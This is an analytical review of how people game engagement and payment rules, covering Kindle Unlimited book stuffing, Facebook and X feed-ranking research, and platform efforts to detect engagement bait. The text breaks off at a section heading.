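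From 1 July 2015, Amazon paid authors for each page that subscribers read. *Amazon to pay authors according to how many pages people read* (Speed, 2015) reports that authors had asked Amazon to link payment more closely to the length of books and how much people read. The new rule removed the advantage of splitting a book into pieces but gave authors a reason to make books longer.

Amazon anticipated the simplest kind of padding. Engadget's *Amazon will pay some authors based on how many pages you read* (2015) points out that larger type or wider spacing wouldn't raise an author's pay, because Amazon measures every book in standard pages. Pictures and charts also count towards a book's length, according to the announcement reproduced in BroadwayWorld's *Amazon Kindle announces the new policy*.

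Even the standard page was a rough measure. Packer found in *The long and the short of the new Kindle Unlimited KENPC recount* that Amazon's revised count reduced the page totals of books whose text had not changed. One novel of 76,600 words fell from 409 pages to 361, which would cut its earnings per complete reading by about 12 percent at the same rate per page. A non-fiction book lost only 4 percent of its pages.

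A more serious weakness was that Amazon couldn't tell whether anyone had read the pages. Schneier explains in *Amazon Unlimited Fraud* that a Kindle recorded which page a reader was on, but not whether they had read the earlier ones. Indies Unlimited's *New Amazon Rules on eBook Bonus Content* (2018) describes how some authors exploited this by putting several books in one file, sometimes reusing the same bonus books, and placing an offer at the front to tempt readers to click through to the end.

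This could greatly increase a book's earnings. At the rate Packer quotes, $0.0045 a page, a full read of the 361-page novel earned $1.62. A stuffed file of 3,000 pages would earn $13.50 if a reader jumped to the last page and Amazon counted the skipped pages as read.

Other authors paid for most of this because everyone shares the same fund, as Friedman notes in *Amazon Wins Arbitration against at Least One Bad Actor in Kindle Unlimited*. Suppose the fund is $1,000 and subscribers read 200,000 pages, so each page earns half a cent. If stuffed books add 50,000 pages that nobody really read, the rate falls to 0.4 cents. An honest author with 10,000 pages read then earns $40 instead of $50, unless Amazon enlarges the fund.

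### Amazon's rules against padding

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes changes that Amazon made in April 2016 to deter people from inflating their page counts. In June 2018, Amazon also limited bonus material. Its current rules, in *Bonus Content*, require authors to put bonus material at the end of the book, list it in the table of contents and keep it to about 10 percent of the book. Under Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*, authors earn nothing when a subscriber rereads a page, and they may not reward people for reading.

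| Rule | What it prevents | What an author could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Standard page size | Larger type and wider spacing | Adding more text |
| At most 3,000 paid pages per title and customer | Payment for extremely long files | Padding a 300-page novel to 3,000 pages |
| Payment only for the first reading of a page | Earning repeatedly from one reader | Repeating material in another title |
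| Bonus material limited to about 10 percent | Adding several other books to a file | Padding the main story |

The last rule is the most direct response to book stuffing, but its effect depends on enforcement. Gaughran (2018) reported in *Amazon Faces Test Of Book Stuffing Policy* that one well-known book stuffer was boasting of a loophole within days. Padding in the main story would be harder to police, because Amazon would have to decide whether a slow chapter belonged in the novel.

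This evidence doesn't show what share of books or payments involved padding. The descriptions of stuffed books come mainly from authors and journalists, who had reason to notice the worst cases, and Amazon's repeated rule changes suggest only that the problem was serious.

A study of average book length wouldn't show whether authors padded their books. Books in Kindle Unlimited may have become longer after July 2015 because authors recombined split novels, or because the service became more attractive to novelists who write long books. Comparing the text of the books would be a better test because it could detect the same bonus story in many of them.

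Data on earnings are also hard to get. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses Amazon book sales figures that don't separate Kindle Unlimited page reads from ordinary purchases. Figures like these can't show how much an author gained from the payment rule.

Some authors gained without padding their books. In Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* (2015), the novelist J. A. Konrath reports making $2,892 from one book in the first month of the new scheme. He says he did better because people tended to finish it, which is what the rule was supposed to reward. The same article describes a newer writer whose income fell, so the change moved money between honest authors as well as towards cheats.

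Subscribers probably lost less than honest authors did, because subscribers paid a fixed fee and could skip the bonus stories. But stuffed books may have made good ones harder to find.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Comments, reactions and reshares counted for more, and clicks counted for less. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) quotes internal documents, disclosed in 2021, on how the change affected publishers and public figures.

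According to those documents, the new score for a post from a newspaper or a politician depended on predictions of whether the user would reshare it and how much the user's friends would then react, comment and reshare. The chance that the user would like the post did not count. A publisher who wanted a higher score therefore had to post things that people would pass on to their friends.

The documents establish the incentive, but measuring how publishers responded would require comparing their posts from before and after January 2018. Germano and colleagues instead studied users, with a mathematical model of popularity ranking and surveys of political opinion.

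In the model, people read news about an uncertain question, such as the benefits of a vaccine. Both their initial opinions and the news items cluster around the truth. People tend to click on items that take their side and items near the top of the ranking. They may then like or share an item, but only if it is close to their own view. The platform ranks each item by

popularity = clicks + η × (likes and shares)

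where η is the extra weight on a like or share.

The key assumption is that people with extreme views like and share more. In the simplest version of the formula, someone exactly in the middle never likes or shares. The chance that someone likes and shares at all is 39 percent at one standard deviation from the middle and 86 percent at two.

Suppose a ranking scores articles by adding their clicks to η times their shares. A moderate article gets 100 clicks and 5 shares, while an extreme one gets 60 clicks and 20 shares. If shares don't count (η = 0), the moderate article leads by 100 to 60. If η is 10, the extreme article leads by 260 to 150. The order changes once η passes about 2.7. The leading article then gets more clicks because it is ranked higher, which helps it stay there.

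Germano and colleagues prove that a higher η increases engagement but also makes people's reading more polarised and less accurate. The result reverses if people with extreme views share no more than anyone else, because most readers are close to the truth and a higher η then moves accurate items up the ranking. They think this case may describe film recommendations and other non-political subjects.

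They propose taxing platforms for each like or share, to discourage them from choosing a high η. By their model, the tax would do harm on subjects where sharing helps accurate items, and they suggest it could vary by subject.

The articles in the model are fixed, so publishers cannot game the ranking. The ranking only changes which articles people see. If publishers could write more extreme articles to attract shares, the harm would presumably be greater.

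### What the surveys found

The surveys compare people who were more exposed to Facebook's change with people who were less exposed.

| | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed group | People who used the internet to form political opinions | Facebook users |
| Comparison group | People who didn't | Users of other social media |
| Period | June 2017 to June 2018 | January 2016 to July 2019 |
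| Responses | 26,558 | 11,234 |
| Share with non-moderate views before the change | 36% | 19% |
| Estimated increase in the more exposed group, relative to the other | 4.6 to 5.8 points | 4.4 to 7.3 points |

The two countries' starting levels aren't comparable because the Italian figure includes everyone who chose left or right rather than a centrist position, while the American one includes only the "very liberal" and "very conservative".

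In Italy, the more exposed group also developed stronger feelings for and against particular parties. The paper reports an increase of 0.9 standard deviations, which would be very large, but the figures in its table work out to about 0.12.

Italy's general election in March 2018 is a serious rival explanation for the increase in non-moderate views, which became statistically significant at about the same time, in the third month after Facebook's change. Germano and colleagues found slightly larger effects when they left out January to March. That excludes the campaign, but the election result could still have affected people's answers from April to June, perhaps more strongly among those who followed politics online.

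The questions in the Italian survey were also about the internet in general, not Facebook. Facebook was by far the country's largest social network, but people who used the internet for political news also read other websites.

The American survey identified Facebook users directly, but it had only three rounds before the change and three after, at irregular intervals. One of the four estimates wasn't significant even at the 10 percent level. The mix of Facebook users may also have changed during those years. If moderate people left, the remaining users would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their mind.

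The similar results in two countries somewhat support an effect on users. However, randomised trials in 2020 that removed reshares or algorithmic ranking for some Facebook users changed what they saw but found no significant change in their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that the trials lasted only three months and couldn't capture the effects of changing the ranking for everyone.

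That reply is reasonable. Publishers had little reason to write differently, as in Facebook's trial of removing quality terms. But the surveys can't separate the effect of new content from that of promoting different existing content, so they don't measure how publishers responded.

### Payments for engagement on X

X, formerly Twitter, began sharing advertising revenue with some creators in July 2023. It first based payments on advertisements shown among the replies to their posts. In late 2024 it switched to engagement from users who pay for a subscription. Both rules gave creators a financial reason to attract replies, whether angry or friendly.

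There doesn't seem to be a study of these payments comparable to Kerkhof's work on YouTube. The introduction quotes X's former head of product on ragebait, but those comments are about the ranking formula, not the payments. X also changed its ranking and its subscription scheme during this period, so an increase in provocative posts after July 2023 would be weak evidence that the payments encouraged them.

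A better study would follow creators before and after they became eligible for payment and compare them with similar creators who remained ineligible. It would also have to examine the posts, because more interesting posts could also draw more replies. People who didn't know which creators were paid could rate the posts for provocation and usefulness. If the paid creators' posts became more provocative relative to the other group's, but not more useful, the payments would be a likely cause.

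## Audits and field experiments on engagement-ranked feeds

Researchers have studied X's ranking much more closely than its payments, because they can study the ranking without the company's help. Volunteers install a browser extension that records the posts in their feeds, and some extensions also reorder the posts before the volunteers see them. Researchers can compare what the ranking promotes with what people say they want.

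Accounts of this research often conflate posts that people engage with, posts that make people angry, and posts written to exploit the ranking. These categories only partly overlap. A photo of a newborn baby can collect hundreds of likes without angering anyone. A sober report of a court ruling can infuriate readers even though its author only wanted to inform them. "Comment YES for the recipe" is written to exploit the ranking but makes hardly anyone angry. Finding more angry posts in a feed therefore doesn't show that anyone wrote them for the algorithm.

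### An audit of Twitter's timeline

An earlier study, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side attracted more engagement on Facebook and Twitter. Its data couldn't show what the platforms' algorithms contributed, and the posts may have attracted more engagement because people follow accounts that attack their opponents.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two timelines for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users from an online survey platform. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for each user. At the same time, the team downloaded the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. At that point, Twitter's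 algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Participants answered questions about all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions the author expressed and those they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their feelings about their own side and their opponents. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

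The table compares the algorithm's choices with the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | – |
| Hostility to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | – | −0.17 |
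| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical tweet from the ranked timeline would be angrier than about 68 percent of those in the chronological one. Readers felt more of every emotion in the survey with the ranked timeline. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back. GPT-4's ratings of the tweet writers' emotions showed the same general pattern, so the result doesn't depend only on how readers interpreted the tweets.

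The last row shows that, overall, people wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological ones, which doesn't support the idea that it mostly shows them things they dislike. They wanted its political choices less than the chronological ones, so they probably liked its non-political choices more.

This design shows how the content of the two timelines differed and how readers reacted to it. It is good evidence that Twitter's ranking favoured angry political tweets. However, only the ranked timeline could include tweets from accounts the reader didn't follow, so some of the difference may come from the wider choice of tweets. The audit also didn't examine why people wrote the tweets, and those who wrote angry ones may have been sincere.

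The long-run effect could be larger than these figures. Twitter users may already have learned to write the tweets that the algorithm promotes, and Milli and colleagues point out that this would put more angry tweets in the chronological timeline too. The algorithm also influences whom people follow. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey, so the averages may not apply to all users.

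### Ranking by what people say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show by their choices, from stated preferences, which they report when asked. They have usually trusted choices more, because survey answers can be poor predictors of what people do. The audit gives a reason to consider both. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, in which the engagement-ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site, but people in the audit said they wanted its political tweets less.

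The team therefore built a third timeline from the tweets each user had already rated, usually about twenty. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new timeline, with ties broken at random.

This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents, and less hostile, almost entirely because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two political sides didn't differ significantly between the two timelines.

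Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the timeline became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. This ranking combines users' stated preferences with the researchers' judgment that hostility is bad. By their own ratings, users lose little, because the tie-breaker chooses only between tweets they rated equally.

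A platform would find this kind of ranking harder to build, because it would have to predict people's answers from a small number of surveys, while the researchers used each person's actual answers. A platform would, however, have a much larger pool of posts to choose from. Some people may be happy to read a polite post from the other side, but the researchers' pool of twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, may not have contained one.

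### Whose values does X promote?

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the posts that X promotes express the values that its users say they hold. In August 2026, 404 Media cited the study in reporting that X's algorithm "feeds off ragebait", but the study did not measure rage or provocation.

The team recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. Each reported how much they cared about 19 basic values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values in posts from the accounts each person followed. The team used these labels to estimate which values made a post more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed. Looking only at followed accounts avoids the problem of the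 wider pool in the Twitter audit.

X promoted posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring for others and being dependable. The next table shows how closely different rankings of these values matched people's own. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
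|---|---|---|
| Values that the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People's values matched the posts from accounts they followed fairly well (0.30 for both parties), but did not match the posts the algorithm picked from among them (−0.15 overall). In a replication, the figure for the algorithm's picks was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The evidence is therefore stronger for a gap between the parties than for the claim that X works against everyone's values.

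Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats reply to posts to object, the algorithm may count the objections as interest and show them more such posts, which attract more objections.

This explanation is plausible, but little data supports it. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement events, and the analysis of individual engagement had 961 labelled events from 149 people. If the same share applied there, the analysis included about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. A summary in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the paper by describing users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The likes and reposts in the table suggest the opposite.

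The party gap may also have a simpler explanation. The paper appears to compare everyone's values with a single list of what the algorithm promotes. If so, a gap would appear if Republicans cared more about tradition and security than Democrats did, even if X treated both parties identically. The mismatch would be real, but it wouldn't show that the algorithm had learned from anybody's arguments.

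A list of values is also an indirect guide to what people want from a feed, since someone who cares most about helping others may open X to follow football. Milli and colleagues asked about the tweets themselves, which is more direct. The newer study shows what X promoted and, more tentatively, what people engaged with, but not what angered them or what authors wrote to suit the ranking.

Users can already try ranking by values. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much weight each value should get. The resulting feeds were very different from the usual ones. Epstein told Stanford HAI that such a tool could echo personal tastes, much as the stated-preference timeline did on Twitter.

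### Experiments that re-rank live feeds

An audit compares lists of posts, so it can't show how using one feed rather than another for weeks affects people. To measure that, researchers have to assign feeds at random.

The most direct test of engagement ranking took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes William Brady's experiment. For eight weeks around the 2024 American election, 2,000 users got a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed that demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts.

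Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Users of the ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. Their posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly, so seeing more outrage didn't noticeably lead them to produce more. Because the researchers built the ranking themselves, they could attribute the extra outrage to it with more confidence than any audit of X allows. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the experiment's engagement formula only imitated those of the larger platforms.

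In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hostile posts rather than the effect of ranking. Their browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed on X, and a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

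The experiment lasted ten days, with the first three used to measure ordinary behaviour. In one trial of 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group, which cut exposure by 91 percent. In a second trial of 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23 percent. Participants then rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100.

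Fewer hostile posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and more hostile posts made them 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). In small surveys inside the feed, people also reported about 5 points less anger in the first trial and 5 points more in the second, on a 100-point scale. The effect on emotions was gone by the final survey. The researchers compare the change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between the parties in the United States, but they measured that change the day after the experiment, and it may not have lasted either.

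This experiment comes closest to identifying content that angers people, because it changed the content and then measured their anger. In an exploratory analysis, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. An engagement formula may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because they are political, rather than because they are hostile.

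The result differs from those of experiments that switched off the algorithm altogether. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly gave users an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative, but it didn't change hostility between the parties. The results could both be true, since replacing the whole ranking changes many kinds of content at once, and their effects on hostility could cancel out.

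### A larger trial with five rankings

The largest successor, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), combined several of these ideas. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. All 9,386 participants used an extension, which changed their feeds on all three sites unless they were in the control group.

Two of the rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, and a fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both parties would value. The fifth added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

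On average, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The broader index of hostility fell by a tiny 0.027 standard deviations. The ranking that also demoted outrage and the one that added news produced the largest reductions in the index, 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. The other three rankings had no significant effect individually.

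The average effect was significant at the 5 percent level, but it was one of ten main outcomes. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, at least one would reach that level about 40 percent of the time. A real effect is still more likely than luck, because the researchers designed four of the five rankings to reduce hostility and all five estimates were in that direction. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the team found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

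The new rankings hardly affected how long people stayed. Daily time fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues infer that platforms can't all be at the point where any social benefit must reduce the time people spend on them. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of adding news and challenging stereotypes. Both replaced some of the content people had chosen to follow, and posts that contradict one's beliefs can be unpleasant even if they do some good.

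None of these experiments identifies content made to exploit the ranking. Creators had no reason to write differently for a few thousand readers, and the researchers didn't record creators' motives. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because creators would adapt to it. But creators could also fake whatever the new ranking rewards. For example, a formula that promotes compassion and personal stories would give them a reason to invent touching ones.

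### The case for engagement ranking

Cunningham, an economist who has worked at social media companies, argues that engagement ranking survives because it keeps users. In the companies' experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on the platform than people with chronological ones, and are substantially more likely to still be using it in the long run. Cunningham also says company leaders care more about long-run retention than about clicks, and would give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in retention.

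This is a stronger defence than pointing to clicks, because a misleading headline can win a click the reader soon regrets, but it is harder to trick people into returning for years. The company trials also ran longer than most of the academic ones and measured what people did rather than what they said they would do.

Cunningham's second argument counts against relying on surveys. Companies have asked users about partisan speech, bad language and other sensitive material, and have often been disappointed to find that users feel fairly positive about it. Such material tends to keep people on a platform, while clickbait and scams drive them away. The Twitter audit partly supports this argument. Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, but a timeline built from their stated wishes still contained about as many attacks on their opponents.

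An experiment also suggests that platforms have a commercial incentive to show toxic posts. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), making people's feeds less toxic cut their daily time on Facebook by about 9 percent and lowered a combined index of engagement on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube by 0.054 standard deviations.

Results from the X trial of hostile posts are less clear. The first version of the paper found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though the differences went in the expected direction. The version *Science* published in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.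 The two versions may differ mainly in their ability to detect a small effect.

Most of the company evidence compares engagement ranking with no ranking. A chronological feed is easy to beat because it gives a friend's wedding no priority over a news site's fortieth post of the day, so beating it doesn't show that engagement is the best thing to rank by. Facebook's trial of removing quality terms showed that predictions of quality can keep users more active. On Bluesky, people with the less toxic feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement-ranked feed.

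Retention is also a proxy. People may keep opening an app because their friends use it, their work requires it, or they have a habit they would like to break, and the company records the same daily visit in each case. Retention also doesn't measure harm to anyone other than the user. A feed that makes people more hostile to their neighbours can still have high retention if they enjoy using it.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. People chose the first kind more often and enjoyed the reading more, but they felt that their time was less well spent, were less willing to pay for the service and felt less inclined to use it again.

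If people acted on that last answer, a platform that ranked by momentary wants would eventually lose its users, and retention would be a better proxy than its critics allow. The company experiments show that engagement-ranked feeds keep at least as many users as chronological ones, but not whether a feed closer to people's ideals would keep more. People can also easily say they intend to stay away from a website and then forget.

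## How platforms detect and demote engagement bait

Ranking posts by engagement gives people a reason to beg for likes and replies, so platforms try to detect these requests and stop rewarding them. Almost all the public evidence about this comes from the companies themselves. Their announcements show what they said they would do, and published code shows what their software can do, but neither shows how much bait a system misses or how many legitimate posts it penalizes.

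### Facebook's 2017 rule

On 18 December 2017 Facebook announced that it would demote engagement bait, or show it to fewer people. Silverman and Huang's *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* gave the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Staffordshire University's *Facebook, Engagement Baiting, And What Not To Do…* (2018) lists the five kinds Facebook named. The examples in this table are invented, except for the Aries line.

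| Kind | What the post asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vote bait | A reaction that stands for a vote | "Like for beach, love for mountains" |
| React bait | A reaction that shows how the user feels or who they are | "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" |
| Share bait | A share with friends | "Share this to enter our prize draw" |
| Tag bait | The names of friends | "Tag someone who is always late" |
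| Comment bait | A particular word, phrase or number | "Comment YES if you miss summer" |

Vote bait works because a vote for any option raises the post's score. The News Literacy Project describes a Twitter version that asked users to like the post for one option or retweet it for the other. Snopes (2017) reported that share bait may offer a reward, such as entry to a contest.

Facebook's staff sorted hundreds of thousands of posts into categories, and the company used them to train a model, called a classifier, to do the same. Facebook first demoted individual posts that used bait. After giving publishers time to adapt, it added stricter demotions over the following weeks for Pages (the accounts of businesses and publishers) that repeatedly used bait. It exempted posts asking for help, advice or recommendations, such as appeals for missing children, fundraisers and requests for travel tips.

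The rule covered only English at first but reached 23 languages by June 2018. Facebook extended it to comments that November and to speech in videos in January 2019. These were two obvious places to move a request after deleting it from the post.

Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018, a few weeks after the announcement. Without some defence against bait, the change would have made begging for comments and reshares more effective.

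### What Meta demotes now

Meta's current guideline, *Engagement Bait*, covers posts that "explicitly request engagement". It exempts specific calls to action, such as finding a missing person or sharing a petition, as well as urgent information about disasters and posts that ask people to show whether they support an issue.

The exemption for issues leaves a large gap. "Share if you support our nurses" appears to be allowed, although it works much like the share bait that Facebook set out to demote. The guideline also misses ragebait, because it covers only posts that "explicitly" ask for engagement. Someone who posts an insult or a deliberately wrong answer can attract hundreds of replies without asking for any.

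According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the penalty for a post can depend on how often the person posting has broken the rules before and how confident the system is in its prediction.

Meta's *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (April 2025) also targets long, distracting captions, often stuffed with hashtags, and captions unrelated to the content, such as airplane facts under a photo of a dog. Accounts that use them can reach only their followers and can't earn money from their posts. This is one of the few platform rules aimed directly at padding.

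In July Meta targeted accounts that repeatedly repost other people's work without credit. PPC Land reports that these accounts lose reach on everything they share and temporarily lose access to Facebook's payment programmes. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* that YouTube announced a similar demotion for re-uploaded short videos in October 2026.

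Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* also include a log of changes to its demotion rules. In July 2025 Meta removed fourteen guidelines, including those on ad farms, low-quality comments and inauthentic sharing, but kept the one on engagement bait. Removing the ad farm guideline is surprising, because the terms against clickbait and ad farms had mattered most in Facebook's own trial of removing quality terms. Meta gives no reason in the log, and it may now handle ad farms through another system.

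A guideline can also stay on the page after Meta has stopped using it. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had not used a listed demotion for fake accounts since 2022, and that the log had omitted the change. The listed bait guideline is therefore good evidence of Meta's stated policy but weaker evidence that Meta still applies the demotion.

### X's payment ban and reply labels

In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that anyone who solicited engagement three or more times would be removed from the revenue-sharing programme. His example was "I'll follow everyone who replies" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*). X also refers these accounts to its policy team for suspension. Bier said that Grok, the company's AI model, had become better at catching violations, but he gave no error rate.

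X later added a defence to its ranking. According to Social Media Today, it had published its feed code in January 2026 and promised monthly updates, after never updating the version it released in 2023. The January documentation, as quoted by PPC Land, said X had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules. Instead, a model based on Grok predicted engagement from each user's history, and X (2026) still described this design in its May release.

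A model that predicts replies does not discount engagement bait on its own, because the replies are real, so the platform has to decide not to count them.

On 19 November X updated its code with labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left the labels switched off. Grok assigns them. In a release around the start of December, the software began checking the top 200 candidate posts for these labels each time it builds a feed. According to the code's description, the ranking ignores a post's predicted replies if it has the reply label. The share and click labels do the same for predicted shares and clicks.

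An outside reader who follows each release couldn't confirm that this affects live feeds, because the last switch in the ranking is not in the public code. The reader thought the switch was probably on, since looking up 200 labels for every feed would otherwise be wasted work. That is a reasonable guess, but engineers also test new systems by running them for a while without acting on the results.

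The 2023 release had similar gaps. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out that it lacked key parameters, model weights and data. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research doubted that publishing part of the newer code would bring clarity, because Grok's role in ranking was unclear. Even if X published the last switch, the code wouldn't show how often Grok labels the wrong posts.

The labels don't deal with anger either, so X changed how it uses predicted replies to address it. Bier told users, in a post quoted by 404 Media, that the company had boosted the reply predictor 15-fold for posts by friends.

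### Lower the rank, ignore the replies or withhold payment

These responses have different effects on the same post. In the introduction's example, a like was worth 1 point and a comment 10. An informative post scored 0.18 and a post begging for comments scored 0.44. The table shows what happens if a classifier correctly labels the begging post as bait, or mistakenly labels the informative post as bait.

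| Response | Begging post, correctly labelled | Informative post, wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Halve the whole score | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Ignore predicted comments | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Withhold payment | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Even with its score halved, the begging post still beats an unlabelled informative post by 0.22 to 0.18. The platform would have to cut the score by about 60 percent to reverse that order, and it wouldn't know the right cut in advance. Posters would also still have a reason to beg harder, because each extra percentage point in the chance of a comment adds 0.05 to the halved score.

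Ignoring the comments removes that reason entirely. It also cuts the begging post's score by 91 percent but the informative post's by only 56 percent, because the informative post depended less on comments. A mistake therefore does less harm to most honest posts. But an honest post that depends on replies, such as a request for medical advice or a good question for a hobby group, would lose just as much as the begging post if it had the same predicted likes and comments. Exemptions for such posts are therefore more important on X than the general argument suggests.

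Withholding payment from people who post engagement bait may lead them to stop altogether, but it doesn't immediately change what users see. It affects only people who post to earn money from the platform, not those selling a product or promoting a political cause. It also can't penalise honest posts by people outside the payment programme.

Platforms can combine these responses, as Meta did with distracting captions, but they can also undermine them by paying for engagement. Cinque (2026), in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*, explains that Facebook decides separately whether a post may stay online, how far it travels and whether it earns money. Its payment programme, which paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, generally pays more for posts that get more engagement, so a baiting post that the classifier misses can gain both reach and money.

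### How to judge a bait classifier

A classifier can flag an honest post (a false positive) or miss a baiting one. When bait is rare, a single accuracy figure hides both kinds of mistake.

Suppose a platform has a million posts and 1 percent of them are bait. A classifier catches 90 percent of the bait and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other posts. It flags 9,000 bait posts and 9,900 others, so more than half of the posts it demotes are not bait. Its overall accuracy is 98.9 percent, slightly lower than the 99 percent a classifier would score if it never flagged anything.

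A stricter threshold might catch only 60 percent of the bait but mistakenly flag just 0.1 percent of other posts. About 14 percent of the flagged posts would then be flagged wrongly. Meta varies the demotion with the system's confidence, which makes sense because a platform can tolerate more mistakes when the penalty is mild.

X's three-violation rule gives little protection to honest creators who post often. If X wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest posts and the mistakes were independent, someone with 300 honest posts would have a 58 percent chance of at least three flags. X's real error rate may be far lower. The policy team could also catch some mistakes before a suspension, though Bier didn't mention a similar check before removal from the payment programme.

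Tests of an engagement bait classifier should count views as well as posts, because one that catches 90 percent of baiting posts could still miss most of the harm if the other 10 percent get most of the views. They should also report results separately for each language, because a classifier that works in English may do badly in Tagalog.

Engagement bait is hardest to detect when creators adapt their wording. "Comment YES if you remember this" can become "I bet nobody remembers this", which contains no explicit request. A test set from the week before launch won't include the new wording. To check whether the classifier still works, the platform would have to draw a random sample of all posts every few months, including those the classifier hadn't flagged, and have people label them without seeing the classifier's results. If those people often disagree about what counts as bait, the rule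 is unclear and no classifier can enforce it consistently.

There don't seem to be any published false-positive or miss rates for either company's bait classifier. Readers can infer little about the error rates of Facebook's classifier from the size of its training set. Researchers were already measuring such errors by 2006, when Ntoulas and colleagues published both kinds for their web-spam detector.

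The companies publish counts of the accounts and posts they catch. PetaPixel's *Meta Cracks Down on Facebook Users Who Steal and Repost Others’ Photos* (2025) quotes Meta as saying it acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in half a year. Bier said X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment cycle. These counts can rise because detection improved, because there was more spam, or because the system flagged more honest users.

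### Before-and-after evidence from Facebook

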